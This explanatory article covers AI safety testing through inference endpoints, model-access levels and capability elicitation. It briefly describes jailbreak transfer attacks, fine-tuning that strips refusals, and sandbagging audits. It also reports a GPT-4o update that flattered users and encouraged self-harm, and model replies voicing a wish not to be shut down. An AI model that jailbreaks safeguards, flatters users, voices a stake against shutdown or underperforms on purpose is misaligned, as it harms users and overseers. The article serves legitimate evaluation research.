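# AI safety testing through an inference endpoint: what can be done without model weights

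## What does an inference endpoint give a tester, and what does it withhold?

AI safety testing means finding out what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to misuse it. Much of this work consists of sending inputs to a model and studying its outputs. This requires an inference endpoint, which is a network address that accepts inputs and returns a running model's outputs, but it does not require the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and the developers of many leading systems keep them on their own servers.

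Inference means using a model after it has been trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person asking an AI system to plan a trip. Most endpoints are application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of rules for exchanging data between programs. Through an API, a script can send ten thousand questions overnight and store every reply, while a person using a chat window has to type them one at a time.

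Testing "without weights" covers more than testing "by inference only". A tester who works by inference only sends input and reads output. But a developer can keep the weights and still let outsiders retrain the model through an interface, as OpenAI did when it let customers train GPT-3.5 further on their own examples.

### From a request to a reply

When a tester sends the words "The capital of Australia is", software on the server first splits them into tokens, the units of text that language models process. A short, common word is usually one token, while a longer one breaks into pieces. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might become "com", "put" and "ation".

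The model then computes a score, known as a logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the only possible tokens are "Canberra" with a logit of 2, "Sydney" with 1 and "a" with 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "Canberra" to 87%, while raising it to 2 lowers "Canberra" to 51% and raises "Sydney" to 31%. At a temperature of 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the software picks the token with the highest logit.

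The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches a length limit. The server then turns the tokens back into text and returns it. Many current models use the same loop to write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning, before the answer. The developer decides whether the tester sees this reasoning raw, in summary or not at all.

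A single reply is therefore one draw from a distribution, and testers usually need many. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand times, a thousand attempts have only a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to tokens. A tester can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a particular answer to compute how likely the whole answer was, without waiting for it to appear. This works best when the answer is short and fixed, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, because a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways. An endpoint may report log-probabilities for tokens that the tester names, for the tokens in the reply, or for the few most likely tokens at each position.

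An inference endpoint usually runs other software alongside the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A system may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and the developer may add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the tester's input. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that an interface can hide such layers and so distort a user's picture of how the model performs. A tester who receives a refusal may not know whether the model or a filter produced it.

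An endpoint also cannot open files or run programs on its own. That takes a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools. The scaffold sends the endpoint the task and a description of the available tools. If the reply contains a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the next step. Testers can write the scaffold themselves and run it on their own machines, so they can use the same endpoint to ask a model single questions or to study it as an agent that acts over many steps.

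### What holding the weights allows

A neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 405 billion weights, which take up about 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte each.

Weights are of little use without the means to run them, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the software that splits text), a description of the architecture, and code that can output the full probability distribution for any input. A tester who has all of these can observe the activations, which are the values the model's nodes take on as it processes an input, and compute gradients,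 which show how a small change in each weight would affect some measure of the model's performance. The tester can also copy the model or retrain it, including to remove its refusals. A developer can quickly close an endpoint account but cannot take back weights it has released.

Testers can have many levels of access between just exchanging questions and answers with a model and having a full copy of it. Bucknall and Trager sorted these intermediate levels into five categories to try to work out the least access that different kinds of research require.

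Sampling covers everything in the request just described: getting output automatically, seeing logits and probabilities, and choosing the algorithm and settings that pick each token. Fine-tuning means training the model further. In basic, supervised fine-tuning, the researcher provides examples of the desired output. More permissive versions let the researcher write the loss function, which is the formula that training tries to minimise, or train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

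Inspecting means reading the model's parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers), activations, gradients, and the information that passes between layers. Modifying means changing these internals while the model runs. For instance, researchers might set one component to zero and see what the model can no longer do. Bucknall and Trager's last category, "meta", covers information and related material, such as the training data, snapshots from different stages of training, families of similar models in several sizes, and facts about the architecture.

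They divide the five categories into nineteen forms of access, and only one, viewing the parameters, gives researchers the weights directly. A developer could in principle offer most of the others through an interface. Researchers can zero out a component without knowing its original value, or train a probe (a small classifier for detecting some feature in the activations) without seeing the activations.

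### Black, grey and white boxes

Discussions of AI audits more often use a shorter scale, borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as sampling probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers material about the system, such as source code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

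The access scale is clear at its ends but not in the middle, because endpoints differ a good deal in what they offer and authors disagree about where the extra features belong on it.

The simplest endpoint is the public product, with its safeguards on and a limit on how many requests a customer may send. A developer can also give testers an endpoint to an unreleased version, so that they can find problems before the public uses it. Refusals and filters can make a model look less capable than it is, so the developer can switch off the input and output filters or offer a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also provide checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at various points during training.

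All of these forms of access are input-output access in the ordinary sense. The tester sends text and reads text, and the only difference is which model or system responds. Raw chain of thought is text too, although the public may not get to see it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, accept this reasoning and class all of these forms of access as black-box. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treating chain of thought as a partial view of the system's operations, hence grey-box, and classing helpful-only models under outside-the-box access.

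| What the tester gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Black-box | Black-box, if before release | Black-box |
| Filters switched off | Not placed | Black-box | Not placed |
| Helpful-only model | Not placed | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Training checkpoints | Not placed | Black-box | Not placed |
| Raw chain of thought | Not placed | Black-box | Grey-box |
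| Log-probabilities or sampling probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the tester's data | White-box | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
| Fine-tuning with the tester's loss function | White-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
| Some activations | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |

Of these, fine-tuning is classified least consistently, so the same experiment on the same interface could carry three different labels. Casper and colleagues put it beyond ordinary grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues count training on custom data as grey-box access and training with a custom loss function as white-box access. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning outside the box altogether.

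The terms have still other meanings in neighbouring fields. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, reserves "grey-box" for an investigator who has a deployment's records (logs, system prompts and traces of an agent's tool use) but cannot see the model's internals. A typical example is a company that has built a service on another firm's model.

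Readers learn little from the labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" unless an author also lists the functions the tester could use. The labels also do not separate inference from training. Log-probabilities are grey-box in all three audit schemes, yet a tester gets them by inference alone, in the same response as the text. Fine-tuning through an API involves training, though the weights stay with the developer throughout.

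### Running an endpoint of one's own

Testers can run an open-weight model without the developer's server by downloading the weights, loading them onto their own or rented machines and sending requests to an address they control. These experiments often use only inputs and outputs, even though the experimenters could inspect the model's internals.

Solaiman and colleagues list several advantages of self-hosting for research: stable access to the same version of the model, no dependence on an outside company, more privacy and unrestricted fine-tuning. The tester also knows which filters are applied to the model, because they chose whether to install them.

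The main obstacle is hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. At about $25,000 each, eight chips cost about $200,000, before servers, electricity and staff. The researchers put the price of using the same model through a hosted API at $16 per million output tokens, so $200,000 would have bought about 12.5 billion tokens. These figures are from early 2025. Renting machines in the cloud avoids the upfront cost, and much smaller models run on a personal computer.

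Testers have no such choice with closed-weight models. No one could host GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two closed models in the comparison, without an arrangement with OpenAI or Anthropic. A tester who wants more than text from such a model has to ask the developer to add it to the interface.

### White-box analysis without the weights

According to Casper and colleagues, a developer could build nearly everything that white-box access offers into an endpoint. They propose "de facto white-box" access, which lets the tester run any analysis on the model indirectly, through an interface on the developer's side, without being able to copy the parameters. Strictly speaking, they classify this as grey-box access that is very close to white-box. But in their table of techniques, it permits every test of the model itself that white-box access permits, including fine-tuning, gradient-based attacks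 (which use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail) and studies of the model's internal mechanisms.

In one version of the idea, a "flexible query API", the developer gives the tester a mock model and mock data to use without restriction. The tester writes and debugs the analysis on these, then submits the finished code. The developer runs the code on its own servers, using the real model and real data, and sends back the results, so the weights stay with the developer.

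The results returned to a tester can leak what the arrangement is meant to protect. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, but that certain combinations of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct parameters. Bucknall and Trager write that anyone with comprehensive access to activations could approximate the weights without much trouble. Charnock and colleagues note that even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. So a ban on downloading weights is not enough, and someone also has to judge which outputs are safe to return. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having those objections adjudicated. In 2024 they described designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure as an open research problem. For auditors who need unrestricted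 access, they suggest on-site work in a secure room at the developer's facilities.

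## Which kinds of safety research need only inputs and outputs?

An endpoint is enough for most research on what a model does. This includes question sets, agent tasks, trials with human participants, consistency tests, debates between models, and most red-teaming (trying to make a system fail or break its rules). Researchers need more than an endpoint to find out why a model behaves as it does or how it would behave after further training.

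The general rule is that a method needs only an endpoint when the quantity it measures is a property of how outputs depend on inputs. For any input x, a model gives each possible output y a probability, written p(y | x). A model's expected score on a set of n questions is its average chance of answering correctly:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ p(correct answer | xᵢ)

A tester can estimate each term by sending question i several times and counting the correct replies. The weights do not appear in the formula, so two models with different weights but the same output probabilities for every input would have the same expected score. They would also be equally persuasive and equally vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its rules forbid. But no amount of querying would reveal whether they reach their answers by different internal steps, or whether the same further training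 would change them in different ways.

The rule concerns what a tester measures, not how the tester searches for it. Anyone with access to an endpoint can check whether a jailbreak works, but gradients can make it much quicker to find one. Testers who can't get a closed model's gradients can use a transfer attack, in which they write a jailbreak using an open-weight model's gradients and then send it to the closed model. Casper and colleagues count this as a black-box technique because it requires only queries to the closed model.

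The rule also ignores how many queries a measurement takes. A tester could estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question thousands of times, so log-probabilities are a property of inputs and outputs even when an endpoint does not return them. But in practice, a tester without them may have to give up a measurement. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of average precision, which summarises how well a system separates two groups, such as harmful and harmless messages, across all possible cut-off points. It requires a probability score for each message, and some APIs return only the verdict.

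Casper and colleagues sorted audit techniques by the access each one needs. Their list includes test sets, several types of attack, fine-tuning and interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal workings. The table below uses the same reasoning to extend their list to agent tasks, human trials, consistency tests and debate.

| Method | Minimum access | Why that suffices | What deeper access adds |
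|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Queries | The score depends only on the answers | Training data can show whether the model has seen the questions before; fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss |
| Agent tasks | Queries, plus a scaffold run by the tester | The scaffold records every action and its result | Raw chain of thought helps to tell a refusal from an inability |
| Human-subject trials | Queries, often through a chat window | The outcome is what people do or believe after using the model | Fine-tuning lets a trial cover customised versions of the model |
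| Manual red-teaming | Queries | The output shows whether an attack worked | Separate access to the filters shows which layer stopped an attack |
| Automated red-teaming | Queries | A program can judge each reply and adjust its next attempt | Probabilities and gradients guide the search |
| Consistency tests | Queries | The tester compares replies to inputs that differ in one feature | Internals may reveal a bias that the replies do not |
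| Debate experiments | Queries | The result is how often a judge picks the right answer after a debate | Fine-tuning can make the models better debaters |
| Log-probability methods | Queries that return log-probabilities | The endpoint reports how likely an answer is | Full logits cover every possible token |
| Fine-tuning | A training interface, then queries | The developer's servers change the weights, and the tester studies the new outputs | The tester can write the loss function and see what changed inside the model |
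| Gradient-based attacks | Gradients | They show which changes to an input would make failure more likely | With activations, a tester can also attack the model's internal states |
| Interpretability | Activations, often with the ability to change them | Researchers can trace which components produce an output | Weights, training data and checkpoints help to explain how the components arose |

Fine-tuning is the only method in the table that requires training. Interpretability researchers have to see or change the model's internals, which ordinary endpoints do not allow.

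### What safety researchers have used

Bucknall and Trager examined how researchers accessed models in 66 AI safety papers. They started with papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had released since 2020, then added relevant papers that cited them. In the table below, an "internal" model is one that the researchers or their organisation built.

| Research area | Internal model | API only | Open model | Mixture | Total |
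|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Five of the six papers that relied on an API alone were evaluations, which test a model's capabilities or safety. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. This fits the rule, but the counts reflect the access researchers had, which was often more than they needed. Company researchers could use their own models, and only one of their 37 papers relied on an API alone, compared with five of the 18 from universities.

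The zero in the alignment row understates how useful an API is for alignment research. Bucknall and Trager's alignment category includes two red-teaming studies and an experiment on scalable oversight (ways for a weaker judge to supervise a more capable model). Elsewhere in their paper, they cite the oversight experiment as an example of research using basic sampling. So five out of 15 is probably a low estimate of how many evaluation papers an API could have supported. The zero for interpretability is more reliable, because in August 2023 the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs did not let users inspect or change activations.

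The sample has other limits. Bucknall and Trager collected it in the first week of April 2023, less than a month after GPT-4's release. Because they started from papers from five organisations that mostly build models, internal access is probably more common in their sample than in safety research as a whole. They also found only seven robustness papers, too few to show a pattern.

### What researchers said they needed

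Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers, six of whom worked on alignment, four on evaluations and two on interpretability. One said there was "still lots of low-hanging fruit" in testing behaviour through inputs and outputs alone. Another thought cheap, extensive sampling could answer important safety questions with fairly good confidence. But a PhD student pointed out that running enough queries for statistically significant results could get expensive.

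Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One gave the example of variable binding, where a user tells the model that X stands for sunflowers and then keeps talking about X. The interviewee said that GPT-4 had little trouble with this, while the open models available at the time struggled. For behavioural research on such abilities, an endpoint to a strong model was more useful than the weights of a weak one. Interpretability researchers had no good option, because the model with the ability was closed and the open models barely had it.

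Eight interviewees complained that APIs came with too little information about the models behind them. Bucknall and Trager describe a case in which an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the answers people prefer. After publication, the author learned that the model had not had this training, so the explanation was wrong, though the observations were still sound. One interviewee raised a similar problem with replies that express a desire not to be shut down. Such replies are more worrying if they emerged without encouragement from the training data, but a tester who sees only the replies cannot tell whether they did.

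Bucknall and Trager concluded that basic sampling is enough for many current evaluations but may not be enough for similar evaluations of future models. One interviewee expected deeper access to matter more as systems became more capable and researchers had more kinds of bad behaviour to worry about. Another said deception would be much easier to study with evidence that did not depend on the model's outputs. But interviewees thought interpretability in 2023 was too immature to provide that evidence. One was "fairly confident" that no existing approach could support confident claims about safety.

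### Open and closed models in wider research

A larger study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology covers AI research in general, not only safety. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identifies eight ways researchers use language models.

Five of the eight uses require the weights:

- continued pretraining, which expands a model's general knowledge with large amounts of new text
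- compression, which makes a model smaller or cheaper to run
- combination, which joins models or parts of models
- hardware benchmarking, which tests how models run on different machines
- modification, which covers other changes to a model

Prompting, which the researchers define as any input-output testing, does not require weights. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals mostly do, though some APIs offer limited versions of both.

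Miller and colleagues found 258 papers that had used open models in ways that required the weights. About 67% of these involved fine-tuning and 27% involved examining the model's internals. They also found 137 papers that had used closed models, of which 129 used GPT-4 or Claude 3. All 129 involved prompting and none involved fine-tuning, so the researchers searched separately for papers that had fine-tuned a closed model through an API. They found eight, all using GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Because these eight came from a separate search, their share of the 137 doesn't show how common API fine-tuning is.

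Most safety research may not depend on weights, even though seven of the eight uses do at least partly. Compression, combination and hardware benchmarking are mainly ways to make models cheaper or more capable. Prompting is counted as one category but includes question sets, red-teaming, consistency tests and many other safety methods.

Some papers in the study show which safety research needs more than inputs and outputs. In one, researchers edited particular layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models to make them resist jailbreaks, which required the weights. In another, researchers weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on a handful of harmful examples through OpenAI's API, which required training but not the weights. They found that fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of more than 50,000 examples also weakened the refusals.

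The study cannot show what share of research on open models requires weights, because Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted those models. They also considered only papers that named a model in the title or abstract, and favoured highly cited ones. Their sample ends in 2024 and covers only two families of closed models, apart from the eight fine-tuning papers.

The boundary Miller and colleagues draw between uses also depends on what APIs offer at a given time. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning API as their yardstick. During the project, OpenAI reduced the API's training data limit from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes but added two training methods. One was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers still list this as a use of open models, because the API did not offer it when the work in the papers was done.

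Researchers sometimes choose an endpoint even when they could download the weights. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests in African languages, evaluated both closed and open-weight models through APIs, using the hosting company Together AI for the open-weight ones.

### The dispute over releasing weights

People who disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models also disagree about what researchers need. Supporters of structured access want developers to keep the weights and let researchers work through a controlled interface. They can point out that such interfaces already support much behavioural research and could support more. Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" that would offer logits, fine-tuning, stable model versions, families of related models and more information about training. Developers would reserve the most sensitive functions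 for the most trusted researchers. The proposal leaves out access to internals, which they considered too sensitive while interpretability methods were so new.

Publishing the weights gives everyone the same access, including people who want to misuse the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that developers generally cannot monitor how people use published weights. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

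But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues also recognise that open weights allow more open research and testing. They note that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. François and colleagues likewise argue that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny. Miller and colleagues add that researchers who rely on an API depend on the company behind it, which can change or remove features mid-project. Most of the fine-tuning and examination in their sample would have been impossible through the closed-model APIs they considered.

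*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* takes the stricter position that closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research and for research that evaluates or compares models. This standard is reasonable for scientists who want to learn about language models in general and can choose which ones to study. It is less useful for safety testing, because testing an open model will not show whether a particular closed model can, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack.

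Much therefore depends on how well findings about open models apply to the most capable closed ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are six to 12 months behind closed ones. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, outside researchers may have to wait that long before they can study it with full access.

Developers could shorten the wait by offering deeper access through an interface. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart already do this for open-weight models, letting researchers work with the internal states of models running on remote machines. However, these services do not have to keep the weights secret. Miller and colleagues think companies with closed models have commercial reasons to limit access, including competition and protecting intellectual property. *Model access for third parties*,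 a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that fine-tuning APIs could leak secrets and enable misuse, but suggests the added risk could be small if, for example, there were only a fifth as many outsiders with access as employees.

Researchers who prefer open weights also depend on what companies decide to release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as companies that had published the weights of frontier models. In July 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model through an API. According to an August 2026 opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

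A decision to publish weights also changes what testers need to do beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, considers input-output testing useful for open-weight systems but notes that this testing cannot assess the risks of modifying them. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators also benefit from being able to fine-tune closed models that customers can fine-tune through an API.

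*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, that decisions about releasing weights depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. If users can reach a model only through an endpoint and cannot fine-tune it, input-output tests examine the same system that users will get. Before a developer publishes the weights, testers would also need to fine-tune the model and check what it can do afterward.

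## How do testers bring out a model's full ability without retraining it?

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester worded the task badly, left out a tool or stopped the run too early. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that testers can attribute a failure to the model and not to the test.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. The paper's example is translating single words from French. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not, because the prompt then supplies the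 ability. On this definition, one good prompt can prove that a model has an ability, but testers can't rule the ability out however many prompts fail, because someone may still find a better one.

A test score is usually a lower bound on a model's ability, so when a developer reports that a model cannot do something dangerous, readers need to know how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. The main exception is a model that saw the answers during training, whose score can overstate its ability. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models questions from a public security competition about attacks on a fictional company, but withheld the log files needed to work out the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50% of the points, while Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%.

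In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) gave an early estimate of how much elicitation can add. They reviewed published techniques and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Some of the techniques involved fine-tuning that took little compute, so the estimate covers more than a tester can do with inference alone.

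### Instructions and worked examples

The prompt is the easiest thing to change, and small details in it can matter. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a study in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Software can now search for good prompts. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method in which a language model reviews records of earlier attempts, describes what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The program keeps every prompt that does best on at least some problems, which stops it from settling too early on one approach. A single rewrite often produced large gains, and the full method could outperform reinforcement learning. The method needs only outputs and a way to score them, so a tester can run it through an endpoint.

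Changing the prompt also has unpredictable effects. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which testers tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Some irrelevant prompts raised scores, and different models responded to different prompts. The best score out of many prompts is partly luck, so it is safer to choose a prompt on one set of questions and measure its effect on another.

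Worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds on simulated customer-service tasks, one of which included worked examples. That scaffold tripled the performance gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But each result rested on 15 tasks, and one set-up solved 11 tasks the first time and 13 when rerun unchanged. The paper also cites a report that the benchmark's official examples for airline tasks overlap with its test questions, which could inflate scores.

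### Reasoning, tools and scaffolds

Many endpoints let the tester choose how long a model reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning lets the model work through steps and catch mistakes, but adding more can stop helping. When Kassianik and colleagues set GPT-5.5 to high reasoning effort on the security questions, this time with the log files, its score went from 81.0% to 81.4% and the cost rose from $56 to $65.

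Tools can help much more when a task requires information the model cannot recall or actions it cannot take without them. On the same questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 19.9% of the points without tools and 88.4% when it could search the logs.

The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, another wrote a plan first, and the third divided planning, acting and checking among three roles. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds. That figure excludes runs that a software fault disrupted, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple scaffold also had a different web tool, which may account for some of the difference.

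On coding tasks, newer models seem less sensitive to the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collected published results that ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, depending on the scaffold, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 combined. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three recent models in three scaffolds and found that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Under a tight token limit, a difference like that could affect the score.

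Even so, testers cannot assume that scaffolds stop mattering as models improve. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to scaffolds, and GPT-5.5's accuracy did vary by only four to six points. But Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder tasks.

### Larger token budgets

Every agent test has a limit on tokens, turns, time or money. Until late 2025, raising that limit rarely changed the results, because many models got stuck early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular then tried much higher limits on some of their private hacking tasks. To keep long runs going, AISI used compaction, which condenses a run's history to fit the amount of text a model can handle at once. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved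 about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The average run at the highest limit cost about $10.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to 14. The upward trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

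*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested whether the same holds in other subjects, using six Anthropic and OpenAI models and five benchmarks. The researchers raised the token limits, let models submit new answers during a run, and compared one long run with ten runs, each a tenth as long. The table gives the average gains in points. The gains overlap, so they cannot be added together.

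| Benchmark | Larger token budget | New answers within a run | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +11.7 (1 million to 10 million tokens) | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 (7.3 million to 10 million) | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 (16 million to 30 million) | +14.4 | +2.8 |
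| HealthBench (medical questions) | +0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | +14.2 | +28.3 |

The budget gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because evaluators already give models millions of tokens on these benchmarks. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on them between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped rising within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when it gets weak or no feedback. The FrontierMath figures are the least certain because they come from only 12 problems.

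### Repeated attempts

A model that usually fails may still succeed if it can try often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of seeing at least one success. A tester who stopped after ten would have a 60% chance of seeing none, and might wrongly conclude that the model could not do the task. At $10 per attempt, the 50 attempts would cost $500. AISI and Irregular suggest also reporting the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Here it would average $200.

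The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An average success rate of 5% across 20 tasks could mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 19. The model would then still solve only one task after 50 attempts at each. Testers therefore need each task's success rate before they use the formula.

Repeated attempts matter most when failures do little harm and someone can recognise a success. A hacker testing attacks on a private copy of a program can see which one works and discard the rest. The same 92% would be misleading for an attack on a live network, where the first failure might alert the defenders, or for a user who received 50 sets of laboratory instructions and could not tell which one was correct. Even random guessing scores well when any correct attempt counts. Ten guesses at a question with four options have a 94% chance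 of including the right answer.

Most of the gains in the table depend on McFadyen and colleagues crediting each run for its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. A small pilot suggested that a language model could often pick out good answers on some benchmarks. Telling models whether each answer was correct also helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, new answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. But the feedback came from an answer key, which doesn't exist for unsolved problems.

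Newer models also gained less from splitting a token budget into many short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Testers with a fixed number of tokens may need to try both.

### Telling refusal from inability

Better prompts and bigger budgets will not reveal an ability if the model refuses to use it. Most scoring programs give a refusal a zero, just like a wrong answer. Kassianik and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 three times on each of 39 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, and it refused in all 117 runs before using any tools. Its score of 0% resulted from its safeguards and gave no information about its hacking ability.

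GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of the 117 runs and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model scored 87.2%. The second set of runs came later, and OpenAI might have changed other things in between, so this was not a controlled experiment. The score of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period. Still, Sol had refused so often that its first score could not have measured its ability.

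When refusals are rare, a tester can rerun the refused tasks. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for testing the security of computer systems, found six refusals in 648 runs that involved writing or revising attack code. Its developers repeated those six runs and excluded the refusals from the capability scores. Rerunning would not have helped with Fable 5, which refused every time.

Some safeguards are harder to notice because they do not produce a refusal. When Fable 5's system flags a biology question, it can pass the question to a less capable model. A tester who does not know this could mistake the weaker model's answers for Fable 5's. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

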